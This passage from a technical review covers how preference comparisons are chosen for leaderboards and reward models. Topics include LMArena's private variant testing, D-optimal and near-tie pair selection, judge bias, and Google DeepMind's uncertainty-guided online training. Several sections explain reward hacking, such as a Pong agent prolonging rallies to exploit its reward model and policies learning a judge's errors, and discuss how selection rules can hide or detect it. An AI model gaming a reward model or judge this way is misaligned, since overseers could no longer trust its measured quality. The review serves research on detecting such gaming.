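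The answer depends on whether the scores differ by chance or because voters preferred some variants. Suppose 50 variants are equally good and each has 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents. Each score then has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest-scoring variant should score about 14 points too high, which is close to LMArena's figure. A 50-point gain from 20 variants would need scores with a standard deviation of about 27 points. That is far more than chance would produce with that many votes, so most of the gain would have to come from real differences in how much voters liked the variants.

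Singh and colleagues also tried private testing. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped and correctly attributed the gap to ordinary noise. But a company that publishes only the higher score still benefits from that noise until enough new votes arrive. Once the model has received as many new votes as it had originally, the part of its lead due to chance should fall by half.

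LMArena also argued that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. That is reasonable if the site's voters have the same preferences as the people who will use the model. Otherwise, choosing the variant with the highest score is a mild form of the optimisation that leads to reward hacking. Singh and colleagues showed that models can learn the voters' preferences. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the site's prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model's rating on the site would rise.

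The company now publishes a list of retired models, and it marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough votes have arrived after release. But the 2026 policy still allows companies to test several variants privately without publishing every score.

### Different pairs for different prompts

A single rating also doesn't show how much a model's strength varies by task. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with a newer version of GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on Python game programming but only 53% on film recommendations. A prompt router, which sends each prompt to the most suitable model, needs this kind of detail.

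*Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (Roy, Ren and Yu, 2026) proposes a method for collecting preferences. It starts with random pairs of models to get rough estimates. Then, for each new prompt, it estimates the chance m that one model in a pair would beat the other on prompts of that kind, and draws a pair with probability proportional to m(1 − m). This makes the two models above about eight times as likely to be paired for a film prompt as for a Python game prompt, if the other pairs' chances are similar.

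This is the Fisher information of a single vote, which doesn't account for how many votes a pair already has. Roy and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest giving priority to the pair with fewer votes as an improvement. For a router, near-ties may also be the least important cases to settle, because either model would serve the user about equally well.

In simulations with 1,000 comparisons, the method usually chose better models than uniform sampling, especially when it estimated each pair's win rate separately. Three other adaptive rules sometimes did worse than uniform sampling. Roy and colleagues then replayed human and AI judgements from three existing datasets and measured how often the resulting choice between two models agreed with the judge.

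The method did best on MT-Bench, which has 80 questions in eight categories and answers from six models. After 100 comparisons, it agreed with the judges nearly 80% of the time, while uniform sampling was barely better than guessing. The size of this gap is puzzling because the six models include GPT-4 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B, and 100 evenly spread comparisons should be enough to tell those two apart. The method also had a clear advantage on about 33,000 older votes from Chatbot Arena.

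The method had no advantage on a newer Arena dataset, from which Roy and colleagues took the five models with the most data, including Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. After 300 comparisons, neither method was much better than guessing. Roy and colleagues suggest that the models were too evenly matched to distinguish using broad categories such as "writing" or "coding". If all pairs are close to even, m(1 − m) is nearly the same for each, so the method samples them almost uniformly.

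### What a reward model can take from a leaderboard

A leaderboard rates whole systems over many prompts, while a reward model scores single responses. With a rating gap of 70 points, the higher-rated model wins about 60% of the time. If a developer labeled that model's response as better for every prompt, about 40% of the labels would contradict the voters' choices. Separate ratings for each kind of prompt would reduce these errors, but they would still give the same score to a model's best and worst answers to similar questions.

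Selecting comparisons for a reward-model dataset also differs from selecting them on Arena. Visitors to Arena bring their own prompts, so Arena chooses only the models, and every vote on a pair of models adds to the same estimate. Someone building a reward-model dataset can choose the prompt and both responses, but usually has only one comparison for each response. A rule that counts earlier votes on the same pair, as Chiang and colleagues' does, would then have no votes to count, so it would need a measure of uncertainty that carries over from similar responses.

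The individual votes are more useful than the ratings because each records a prompt, two responses and a choice, which is the data a reward model trains on. But the votes are noisy. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students judge a sample of the comparisons after carefully fact-checking the answers. Voters agreed with the students on 73% to 83% of comparisons, while pairs of students agreed with each other on 79% to 90%. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. A reward model trained on such votes could fail to penalize the same errors.

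New public votes could also serve as the separate standard needed to detect reward hacking. This check is much weaker if the developer trained the reward model on Arena votes or used Arena scores to choose which version to release.

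## Fisher information and the choice of pairs for reward models

Glicko could treat each AI response as a player, but with only about one comparison per response, the ratings would be of little use. If two new responses start at 1500 with a rating deviation of 350, one comparison moves the winner to 1662 and the loser to 1338, and lowers each deviation only to 290. A response that no judge has seen keeps its deviation of 350, even if it is almost a copy of one that judges have compared. A policy in training also keeps producing new responses, and each would start at the default rating and deviation.

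Reward models avoid this problem for ratings by computing each rating from features of the text. In *Active Reward Modeling*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) compute the ratings' error bars from those features too. They measure how uncertain the weight of each feature is, then choose the comparisons that should reduce that uncertainty most.

### Error bars from shared features

The final layer of a reward model multiplies a list of features, φ, by a list of weights, θ, and adds up the results:

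r(prompt, response) = φ · θ.

For a pair of responses, let x be the difference between their feature lists. The Bradley–Terry chance that the first one wins is then p = σ(x · θ). The Fisher information about the weights from a set of comparisons is a matrix:

M = the sum over pairs of p(1 − p) × xxᵀ.

The outer product xxᵀ is a matrix of the products of every pair of entries in x. It captures which features differ between the two responses, and by how much. The factor p(1 − p) is the information in a single result. A useful comparison therefore needs two responses with clearly different features and a result that is hard to predict.

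The inverse of M does the job of Glicko's rating deviation. It gives the approximate variance of the estimated reward difference for any pair, whether or not a judge has seen it:

v = xᵀM⁻¹x.

Shen and colleagues choose the batch of pairs that gives M the largest determinant. This makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible, because its volume is proportional to one over the square root of the determinant. The method is D-optimal design, which the work on exam scripts also uses.

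A "past-aware" version adds the information from earlier labels to M before computing the determinant. One more comparison then raises the logarithm of the determinant by log(1 + p(1 − p)v), the formula from the Stanford slides. If the uncertainty about the weights is approximately Gaussian, this version ranks individual pairs in the same order as expected information gain.

### A worked example with two features

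Suppose a reward model has only two features, detail and warmth, and currently gives each a weight of 1. Four pairs are available:

| Pair | Difference in detail | Difference in warmth | Chance that the first response wins | p(1 − p) | Information added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: nearly identical | 0.1 | −0.1 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| B: different but equally good | 1 | −1 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
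| C: one is more detailed | 1 | 0 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| D: one is far better on both | 3 | 3 | 99.8% | 0.0025 | 0.04 |

The last column is p(1 − p) times the squared length of x. Pairs A and B are both near-ties, but A adds a hundredth as much information as B because its responses are almost the same. A also adds less than the lopsided pair D.

If the budget allows two comparisons, the determinant is 0.049 for B and C, 0.022 for B and D, 0.0005 for A and C, and exactly zero for A and B. A rule that picks the pairs closest to even odds would choose A and B. Both pairs trade detail against warmth in equal amounts, so judgments on them can show whether one feature is worth more than the other, but not whether either is worth anything. Pair C supplies that missing information. If judges disliked both features equally, A and B would still be near-ties.

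These error bars also apply to new responses. For example, if two unseen responses differed by 1 in warmth but not in detail, their estimated reward difference would have a standard error of about 0.30 after 100 comparisons like B and 100 like C, even though no judge had compared a pair like that.

Real batches are too large to check every combination. For each pair, Shen and colleagues therefore calculate how much the determinant for the whole candidate pool would fall if that pair counted slightly less, and they keep the pairs with the largest effect. In the example, this shortcut also selects B and C. But it scores each pair separately, so two copies of the same pair get the same score and can both enter the batch. Selecting by the full determinant would make such duplicates less likely.

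The method also treats the features as fixed, although the network learns them along with the weights. M leaves out uncertainty about the earlier layers, and p comes from a model that may still be poor. Liu and colleagues point out that nobody has fully studied how good such local approximations are for deep reward models.

### Tests with simulated judges

Shen and colleagues first released their experiments under the title *Reviving The Classics*. The experiments used prompts from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets, three open models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and LLaMA3-8B), and existing reward models in place of human judges. The new reward model was a small network with three hidden layers of 64 units, whose input was a language model's numerical summary of each prompt and response.

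In each round, the program drew 500 prompts with ten responses each and sampled 20,000 candidate pairs. Each selection rule picked 125 to 1,000 of these pairs for the simulated judge to label, and the program retrained the network on all the labels so far. Shen and colleagues tested the two D-optimal versions against six other rules, including random choice, near-ties, the largest predicted reward gaps, and a version of the determinant without p(1 − p). They also tested BatchBALD, which extends Houlsby and colleagues' information gain to whole batches.

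Shen and colleagues measured how well each reward model ranked 500 responses to the same prompt, and how good its top choice was according to the simulated judge. The D-optimal versions did best on both measures, and their results varied less between runs. The results are reported as learning curves, and Shen and colleagues don't say what percentage of labels the method saved.

Smaller batches worked better for the D-optimal rules, perhaps partly because the shortcut can pick fewer redundant pairs before the model retrains. Retraining on 10,000 labels took a few minutes, so frequent updates would be practical. In a separate demonstration with two-dimensional data, D-optimal selection often compared many items with the same item, which resembles pairwiseLLM's use of anchors for essays.

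### Comparing answers to different prompts

Reward-model datasets normally compare two responses to the same prompt, but the formula for M does not require this. When Shen and colleagues allowed comparisons between responses to different prompts, every selection rule became more efficient, and near-tie selection improved most. This may be because two equally good answers to different prompts are less likely to be nearly identical, so more of the near-ties would resemble pair B than pair A in the worked example.

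Sun and colleagues had already found that similar pairs can work badly. They used a simulated judge to rank ten responses to each prompt, then built a training set from the two middle-ranked ones. Reward models trained on these pairs often failed to pick better responses than the language model produced without them. Comparing responses across prompts gave much better results. When the pairs were instead the best and worst of the ten, comparing across prompts made little difference.

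Pairs drawn at random were about as close in quality as the middle-ranked pairs, so ordinary datasets may have the same weakness. Noise in the judgments is part of the problem. In one of Sun and colleagues' calculations, judges prefer the better of two random responses only 67% of the time when quality varies between responses about as much as the judges' noise does.

A simulated judge can compare responses to different prompts because it scores every response on one scale, but people may not be able to. A person may have no sensible answer when asked whether a good recipe is better than good tax advice, although it might be easier to say which of two responses is more harmful. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that what a reward model learns from one prompt may not transfer to another. Some of the labels would also teach the model how prompts differ, which doesn't help it choose between two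 answers to the same prompt.

### The case for near-ties

The goal of D-optimal design is to estimate all the weights precisely. Zhao and Jun (2026) argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that this is the wrong goal. They want the reward model to predict the preferred response in every pair of a fixed pool, which requires knowing the sign of each reward difference but not its exact size.

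Their simpler rule picks the pair with the highest value of

confidence width − |estimated reward difference|.

Suppose one pair has an estimated difference of 3 and a confidence width of 2. Its interval runs from 1 to 5, so the sign is settled, and it scores −1. Another pair has an estimated difference of 0.2 and a width of 0.5. Its interval runs from −0.3 to 0.7, and it scores 0.3. Zhao and Jun's rule selects the second pair. If the widths are two standard errors, past-aware D-optimal selection would select the first, because its variance is 16 times as large and its smaller p(1 − p) only partly offsets that.

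The rule favours near-ties only while they are uncertain. In the example with detail and warmth, it would select pair B over pair A, because the nearly identical responses in A have a much narrower interval.

A second algorithm comes with a guarantee. It divides the labels among pairs so as to minimise the worst ratio of uncertainty to reward difference:

ρ* = the minimum over allocations of the maximum over pairs of v / (true difference)².

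Here v is the variance that an allocation would leave after one label's worth of information. The algorithm correctly predicts the preferred response in every pair, with a probability that the user can set as close to 1 as they like. The number of labels it needs grows with ρ*, apart from logarithmic factors and other terms, including a warm-up phase. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound on the number of labels that any method with the same guarantee needs. If no pair has a preference stronger than 88% to 12%, ρ* is at most 1.2 times the corresponding quantity in the lower bound. If the preference in some pairs reaches 99.3%, the factor could be as large as 19.

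The paper illustrates the possible saving with d pairs that share no features. The true difference is 1 for every pair except one, where it is a small value, ε. A rule that evens out the uncertainty needs on the order of d/ε² labels, while the paper's simpler rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε². For 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Half of those 200 labels go to a single pair whose better response wins only 52.5% of the time. This allocation makes sense if every wrong prediction is equally bad. But a policy loses little by choosing the worse of two nearly equal responses, so a developer might prefer to use the labels on other pairs. The theory also assumes that no pair is exactly tied, and the number of labels grows without limit as the smallest difference approaches zero.

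The guarantee also requires judges to label all the chosen pairs again, and the algorithm fits the final model only to the new labels. The second round is necessary because the confidence bound does not hold when earlier results influence which pairs judges see, a known problem in adaptive judging of school essays. The simpler rule skips this round, so the bound doesn't strictly apply to its confidence intervals.

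Zhao and Jun tested the simpler rule on human preferences from Anthropic's dataset, using fixed features from Gemma 2 and batches of 50 labels. Over 50 runs, it predicted unseen preferences more accurately than the five alternatives, which included random choice, D-optimal design and pure near-tie selection. D-optimal design did well early and then stalled, while near-tie selection started slowly and almost caught up. Zhao and Jun attribute the stall to their D-optimal rule not using the labels, but their formula does use them, through p(1 − p).

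They also had the reward models choose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models judged the results, and at all three label budgets they preferred the responses chosen by models trained with Zhao and Jun's rule to those chosen by models trained with each alternative. The advantage over D-optimal design was among the smaller ones, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

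In a test on artificial data, choosing pairs only by how close they were to a tie worked poorly. The pool contained 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones. Apart from their small reward differences, the hard pairs all differed along the same direction in feature space. Near-tie selection kept choosing these pairs, which gave little information about the other features. It determined the sign of the reward difference for far fewer pairs than any other rule, while a practical version of Zhao and Jun's guaranteed algorithm did so for the most pairs.

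### Near-ties and biased judges

A judge's bias also has the most influence on near-ties. Suppose a judge adds 0.5 to the reward difference in favour of the longer response. If two responses are equally good, the longer one wins 62% of the time instead of 50%. If the shorter one is better by 3, the bias only lowers its chance of winning from 95% to 92%. The experiment with dot pictures showed that people have similar habits.

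*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why checking a judge on random pairs beforehand may not be enough. Errors that cancel out across random pairs can stop cancelling when a selection rule changes the mix of pairs. For example, a judge's preference for length might do no harm overall if the longer response is better in half of all pairs. But if the selected pairs were mostly ones in which the longer response was also slightly more formal, that preference would distort the reward model by teaching it to reward formality.

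Their solution is to estimate the judge's bias alongside the human reward, using some human labels, and to choose pairs that help to tell the two apart. They subtract the part of the information that could equally well reflect bias:

useful information = A − CD⁻¹Cᵀ.

A is the apparent information about the human reward, D is the information about the bias, and C measures how much they overlap. If the more accurate response is also longer in every selected pair, by the same proportion, the judge's labels can't separate a preference for accuracy from a bias towards length, and the useful information is zero. Including pairs in which the more accurate response is shorter reduces the overlap. The method also gives more weight to reward errors that would change the policy.

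Du and colleagues tested the method on Chatbot Arena comparisons with stored judgements from 17 AI judges. They measured regret, here the distance between the policy implied by each reward model and that implied by a reference model of human preferences. They averaged the results over 15 combinations of label budgets and 15 random splits of the data.

| Selection rule | Regret (thousandths) | Accuracy in predicting human choices |
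|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| Near-ties | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| Bias-adjusted | 1.99 | 58.27% |

Training on near-ties made the reward model worse than it was before the new labels. D-optimal selection halved the regret of random choice, and the past-aware version did about as well, with a regret of 2.46. Adjusting for bias reduced regret by another 19%. Since D-optimal selection achieved most of the improvement without that adjustment, narrow coverage of the features probably hurt near-tie selection at least as much as bias did.

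The differences in accuracy are tiny, however. D-optimal selection was slightly less accurate than random choice, so its advantage depends on how well the reference model represents what people want. The tests used at most 512 new human labels, but this count excludes 8,575 earlier comparisons with both human and AI judgements, which Du and colleagues used to learn the judges' biases. According to their theory, the bias adjustment can do more harm than good when there is too little of this earlier data.

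Given these results, near-ties would be a poor choice for a developer whose judges share a bias that the reward model doesn't account for, or whose near-ties are mostly pairs of similar responses. Human judges also often disagree. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) puts typical agreement between labellers at 60% to 75%. If judges answer close cases carelessly, a near-tie provides even less information than p(1 − p) suggests.

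### Keeping the selected prompts varied

Melo and colleagues had dealt with redundant pairs a year before Shen and colleagues, by a different route. Their method, BAL-PM, uses an ensemble of small networks on top of a fixed language model, and gives each candidate the score

information gain from the ensemble + w × variety of the selected prompts,

where w sets the balance between the two. The first term is Houlsby and colleagues' measure of disagreement. The second is an estimate of entropy, which is higher when the selected prompts are spread widely across the language model's feature space. BAL-PM updates this second term after every choice, so a prompt becomes less attractive once the batch contains others like it.

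The experiments used real human judgements of summaries of Reddit posts. BAL-PM needed about 33% fewer labels than random choice to predict these judgements equally well. It needed about 68% fewer on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, but those articles served only to test models trained on Reddit posts. The reduction on Reddit posts stayed at 31% to 33% when Melo and colleagues replaced the 7-billion-parameter language model with models of 70 and 140 billion parameters.

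Choosing pairs by information gain alone did no better than random choice on the Reddit data. Only about 70% of the prompts in its batches were distinct, while almost no BAL-PM batch repeated a prompt. The ensemble can be equally uncertain about many similar pairs, and its uncertainty about the rest doesn't fall until it is retrained on labels for the first few.

The savings look large partly because the learning curves are flat. On the Reddit data, the average loss was mostly between 0.61 and 0.63, compared with 0.69 for guessing, so a small improvement in prediction corresponded to thousands of labels. Melo and colleagues didn't test whether the reward models trained better policies. They warn that the variety term could favour nonsensical prompts, which may lie far from everything else in feature space.

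*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to DPO, whose implicit reward for a response depends on how much more likely the policy is to write it than the starting model was. ActiveDPO replaces last-layer features with the gradient of this reward, which is how much the reward would change if each of the policy's parameters changed slightly. The rule selects pairs whose gradient differences are unlike those of earlier pairs. It resembles v in the D-optimal formula but has no p(1 − p), so a pair's closeness doesn't affect its choice.

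Lin and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B on summarisation and question answering, with 50 new comparisons per round. ActiveDPO generally produced policies with higher average reward than random selection or two earlier selection methods did, but its lead had disappeared by the last round for Llama-2 on summarisation. Lin and colleagues expect the methods to differ less with larger models or very noisy data. The same reward model labelled the comparisons and scored the final policies, so the experiment could not detect reward hacking.

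## Google DeepMind's tests of uncertainty-guided questions

A policy's responses change as it trains, so labels on its old responses become less useful. Most selection rules for reward models still pick pairs from responses written before labelling starts. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested a method that keeps requesting labels on the policy's latest responses and uses an ensemble's disagreement to choose which two to compare. It needed less than a tenth as many labels as ordinary training, although only part of that reduction came from how it chose pairs.

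### Earlier experiments

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind were already choosing questions by ensemble disagreement in 2017. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. Three reward models predicted the choices for about ten times as many pairs of clips as people would compare, and people were shown the pairs on which the predictions varied most. In some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. Christiano and colleagues called the method a "crude approximation" and suggested choosing pairs by the expected value of the information instead.

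Collecting labels throughout training mattered more. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal, and agents exploited what it missed. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies went on indefinitely.

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, tested several rules for choosing which responses to compare. The language model, Gemini Nano, wrote 100 responses to each prompt, and a simulated judge compared two of them. Gemini Nano stayed fixed while the reward model learned. An ensemble of ten small networks supplied the uncertainty estimates.

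| Rule | How it picks two of the 100 responses |
|---|---|
| Passive | At random |
| Boltzmann | At random, favouring responses with a high estimated reward |
| Infomax | The pair whose predicted outcome varies most across the ensemble |
| Double Thompson sampling | The favourite of one randomly drawn ensemble member against the favourite of another |

To test each reward model, Dwaracherla and colleagues used it to pick the best of 100 responses to each new prompt, and the judge compared these picks with ordinary Gemini Nano responses. Double Thompson sampling did best, matching the level passive selection reached with 30,000 labels while using about a tenth as many. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind, perhaps because it also sends the judge responses already known to be poor. If the ensemble is uncertain which of two bad answers is worse, infomax may select that pair,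 while double Thompson sampling usually won't because no ensemble member ranks either answer first.

The tenfold saving may be partly due to how the reward models were trained. Each one used only the latest 3,200 labels, so after 30,000 labels the passive method had dropped almost nine-tenths of its data. Keeping all the labels might have helped the passive method catch up.

Dwaracherla and colleagues also tested whether the ensemble's disagreement was meaningful. The ensemble predicted single comparisons about as well as one ordinary reward model but was much better at joint predictions, which give a probability to several results together. For example, if two judges see the same pair, an ensemble split evenly between predictions of 0.1 and 0.9 gives an 82% chance that they agree, while one whose members all predict 0.5 gives a 50% chance. Joint predictions can therefore help show whether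 an ensemble treats judgement noise as a lack of data.

### One round of training

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained the policy as well as the reward model. Their policy was a version of Google's Gemma with nine billion parameters, which had learned from example answers but not yet from comparisons. Each round of training has five steps:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts.
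2. For each prompt, an ensemble of 100 members predicts the results of all 120 possible comparisons. The method selects the pair whose predicted choice probability varies most across the ensemble.
3. A simulated judge chooses the better response in each selected pair.
4. The reward model and the ensemble adjust to fit the 64 new choices.
5. The policy learns from the reward model's scores, and the next round starts with the updated policy.

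At this rate, 20,000 labels take 313 rounds.

The reward model is a large language model with small networks, called heads, on top. One head gives the scores that train the policy, and 100 others only measure uncertainty. Because all the heads share the large network, the extra ones add well under 5% to its nine billion parameters.

Each uncertainty head combines two small networks, one that learns from the labels and one that keeps its random starting weights. The learning network can compensate for the random one only where there are plenty of labels, so the heads agree there and disagree where labels are few. The heads can't represent uncertainty about the features they all share, and neither can D-optimal selection. Asghari and colleagues suggest modelling uncertainty deeper in the network as future work.

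The rule uses the variance of choice probabilities, so it ignores score disagreements that wouldn't affect the choice. If half the heads score one response 5 points above the other, and the remaining heads score it 8 points above, they all give it more than a 99% chance of winning, so the variance is almost zero.

The rule also tends to avoid pairing near-duplicate responses. One example prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral." Asghari and colleagues generated this example before training the ensemble on any labels, so the disagreement came from the heads' random weights. At that stage, the variance mostly reflects how different the two responses' features are.

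This is essentially the infomax rule that underperformed in 2024, and other experiments with similar rules have produced conflicting results. It may work better here because the policy is learning too. In 2024, Gemini Nano kept producing the same kinds of poor responses, and infomax could keep selecting them for comparison. A policy that improves should produce fewer of them. Asghari and colleagues did not report a comparison with double Thompson sampling, which might have done better still.

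### Keeping the policy from collapsing

To train the policy on two responses, the method changes the log-probability of the first in proportion to

P(first beats second) − ½ + ε,

where P comes from the reward model and ε is a small positive constant that Asghari and colleagues call an "affirmative nudge". Each pair enters the calculation twice, once in each order. If the reward model gives the better response an 80% chance, the signals without the nudge are +0.3 for the better response and −0.3 for the worse one. With an ε of 0.01, for example, they become +0.31 and −0.29.

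Without the nudge, the policy improved for a while and then collapsed. Using a version from before the collapse or lowering the learning rate avoided the problem, but both gave worse results than the nudge. The collapse may have happened because making a bad response less likely doesn't determine what the policy will write instead, which could be even worse. The nudge slightly favours whatever the policy already writes, which may keep it closer to sensible text.

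The policy also learns from many responses that no judge has seen. In each round, it trains on the labelled pairs and on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to the same prompts. It then writes 16 responses to each of 64 further prompts and trains on the two highest-scoring and two lowest-scoring, without new labels.

Asghari and colleagues penalise distance from a moving average of the policy's parameters, instead of the usual distance from the starting model. This discourages sudden changes, but the policy can still move far from where it started over many rounds. The main protection against reward hacking is therefore that the judge keeps receiving new responses.

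Choosing pairs by disagreement could weaken this protection. Suppose the policy learns to produce a kind of response that all 100 heads overrate equally, and one of the 16 responses to each prompt is of this kind. Random selection would send that response to the judge for one prompt in eight, or about eight times per round, but the variance rule might never select it because the heads agree on its score.

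### How much came from choosing pairs

Asghari and colleagues compared four methods, which differ in what the judge compares and how often the policy is updated:

| Method | Responses the judge compares | Policy updated |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Two random responses from the starting policy | Once all labels are in |
| Periodic | Two random responses from the latest policy | Every 25,600 labels, retraining from the start |
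| Online | Two random responses out of 16 from the current policy | Every 64 labels |
| Information-directed | The most uncertain pair out of 16 from the current policy | Every 64 labels |

The Google DeepMind researchers measured each policy's win rate on 1,000 new prompts. The win rate is the average probability that the simulated judge would prefer the policy's response to the starting policy's. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the information-directed method matched the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000.

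The curves for periodic and online training lie between these two. The Weekly Salt's newsletter review, *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, notes both methods help but "do not close the gap". The periodic method's first update comes at 25,600 labels, so it could hardly have helped by 20,000.

The gap between the online and information-directed curves best measures how much pair selection contributed. The two methods also use different heads, but Asghari and colleagues found that the more complex kind did not help the other methods. They give a number only for the combined saving from continual updating and pair selection. Since online training did better than offline training, pair selection must account for only part of that saving. For example, if online training with random pairs had needed 50,000 labels to reach the same win rate, continual updating would account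 for a fourfold saving and pair selection for a further 2.5-fold saving. According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier work on active exploration achieved two- to fivefold savings.

The gap between offline and online training also reflects differences other than the timing of the labels. The offline method trains its policy on two random responses per prompt, while the online method also uses the best and worst of 16 responses, a second set of prompts and the nudge. Some of these changes might improve offline training without any extra labels. Asghari and colleagues did tune every method by trial and error, including the offline baseline.

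### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that their method would need only a million labels to match offline training on a billion, a thousandfold saving. This is an extrapolation. They fitted the following curve to the results of each method:

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b).

Here n is the number of labels, and a and b are fitted constants. The win rate is 50% when n equals a, and a larger b makes it rise faster as labels accumulate.

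If both curves have this form, the saving grows as a power of n, and the power depends on the ratio of the two values of b. For the saving to grow from tenfold at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold at a million, b has to be about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline training. If the ratio were 1.5, the saving at a million labels would be about 70-fold.

The experiment had only 200,000 training prompts, with one comparison for each, so the projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times as many labels. The formula also assumes that both methods would eventually win nearly every comparison. In Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiments, every method's win rate seemed to level off, which they attributed to the limited size of the reward model. If either method's win rate levels off well short of 100%, the projection could be much too high or much too low.

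### One judge for training and testing

A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback supplied all the labels and computed the final win rates. The experiment therefore measures how quickly the policy learns this reward model's preferences. This is a reasonable test of sample efficiency, because the reward model is much larger than the policy and its preferences are not trivial to learn. But learning the reward model's biases also raises the win rate, and a more efficient method might simply learn them faster.

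The test can detect some reward hacking. If the policy exploited errors in the reward model that the judge doesn't share, its win rate would fall. But the test can't detect a policy exploiting the judge's own errors. Detecting that would take fresh human judgements or at least a different judge. The closest thing to independent evidence is a few sample responses. In one, a policy trained with the new method solves a short maths problem that an offline-trained policy gets wrong. Asghari and colleagues chose these examples because they were simple and extreme, so the examples don't show how often such improvements occur.

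Dwaracherla and colleagues describe in more detail a similar simulated judge built on an earlier Gemini Pro. It predicted people's choices correctly for about 75% of the comparisons in Anthropic's datasets. When asked twice about the same pair, it gave the same answer 62% of the time on average, roughly as expected if the better response won 74% of the time. This rate of agreement is within the 60% to 75% range that Melo and colleagues give for human labellers agreeing with each other, so the amount of noise seems realistic. But every simulated choice is an independent draw from the Bradley–Terry formula, which doesn't account for real judges getting tired, misreading answers or being biased.

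Christiano and colleagues used both human and simulated labels. On most of the Atari games, human labels worked as well as simulated ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. On the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, except in one task where they did better because people were asked to favour robots that stood upright. Christiano and colleagues suggest that human labels sometimes did worse on Atari because workers made mistakes, were inconsistent with one another, and labelled at an uneven pace.

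An uneven pace could be a particular problem for Asghari and colleagues' method, because each round has to wait for 64 judgements. If a round took an hour, 20,000 labels would take 13 days of continuous work. Larger batches would reduce the waiting but update the policy and the uncertainty estimates less often, which might reduce the saving.

Other researchers would also find it hard to repeat the experiment. The prompts come from an internal Google collection, and Asghari and colleagues say they did not intend to provide enough detail to reproduce the results.

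### When optimism wastes comparisons

Another approach to exploration changes what the policy writes instead of selecting from responses it has already written. Optimism-based methods train the policy as if uncertain responses were about as good as the data allow, so it tries them more often. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show that these methods can keep comparing the wrong responses for a very long time.

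One example has three possible responses: A is worth 1, while B and C are worth 0. The method measures its uncertainty about each response relative to a fixed benchmark, here A, but draws both responses for each comparison from the current policy. If the policy starts by choosing all three equally often, there is a 4 in 9 chance that neither response in the first comparison is A.

After that, it is still uncertain how B and C compare with A, so optimism makes the policy favour B and C. The next comparison will almost certainly leave out A too. The judge keeps comparing B with C, which never resolves the uncertainty that made the policy favour them.

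The policy's chance of writing A falls to at most e^(−R/β), where R is the largest reward the method considers possible and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Li and Yan prove there is at least a 16% chance that the policy remains well short of the best one for e^(R/β)/2 rounds. That is about 11,000 rounds if R/β is 10 and over 240 million if it is 20.

Li and Yan show that comparing each new response with one from the benchmark can also fail. If the benchmark's responses are usually poor, the new response nearly always wins, so the results can't be used to tell which of the good responses is best.

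Li and Yan propose comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous version, and measuring uncertainty relative to the current policy. This should keep the comparisons informative as the policy improves. They prove that the method avoids the exponentially long delay, but only for a single prompt with a fixed list of possible responses. Their bound on the total loss also grows at least as fast as the square of the list's length, so it is too large to be useful for a language model, which can write an enormous number of responses.

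Asghari and colleagues' method doesn't have this flaw, because it measures uncertainty about the same pair the judge will compare. Drawing 16 responses also helps. In Li and Yan's example, a policy that still chose equally among the three responses would miss A in all 16 draws only 0.15% of the time. But the rule can't select a response the policy doesn't write. If the best kind of response appears once in 10,000 attempts, it will be among the 16 candidates for only about one prompt in 625.

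Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to keep the policy from abandoning such responses too early. They argue that existing exploration bonuses are hard to estimate from limited data, so a few unfavourable results can make the policy stop producing a kind of response that might be valuable. Their method, DEPO, adds a bonus to DPO training that is larger for pairs unlike those already judged. The bonus is based on the same kind of error bar as D-optimal design but, like ActiveDPO's rule, omits the factor p(1 − p).

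Zhang and colleagues report that DEPO consistently outperformed other online methods on several benchmarks. However, the practical version calculates the bonus only for responses that have already appeared in a comparison. The bonus can encourage the policy to return to responses it has rarely tried, but it doesn't directly reward responses the policy has never generated.

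## ActiveUltraFeedback's comparison of selection rules

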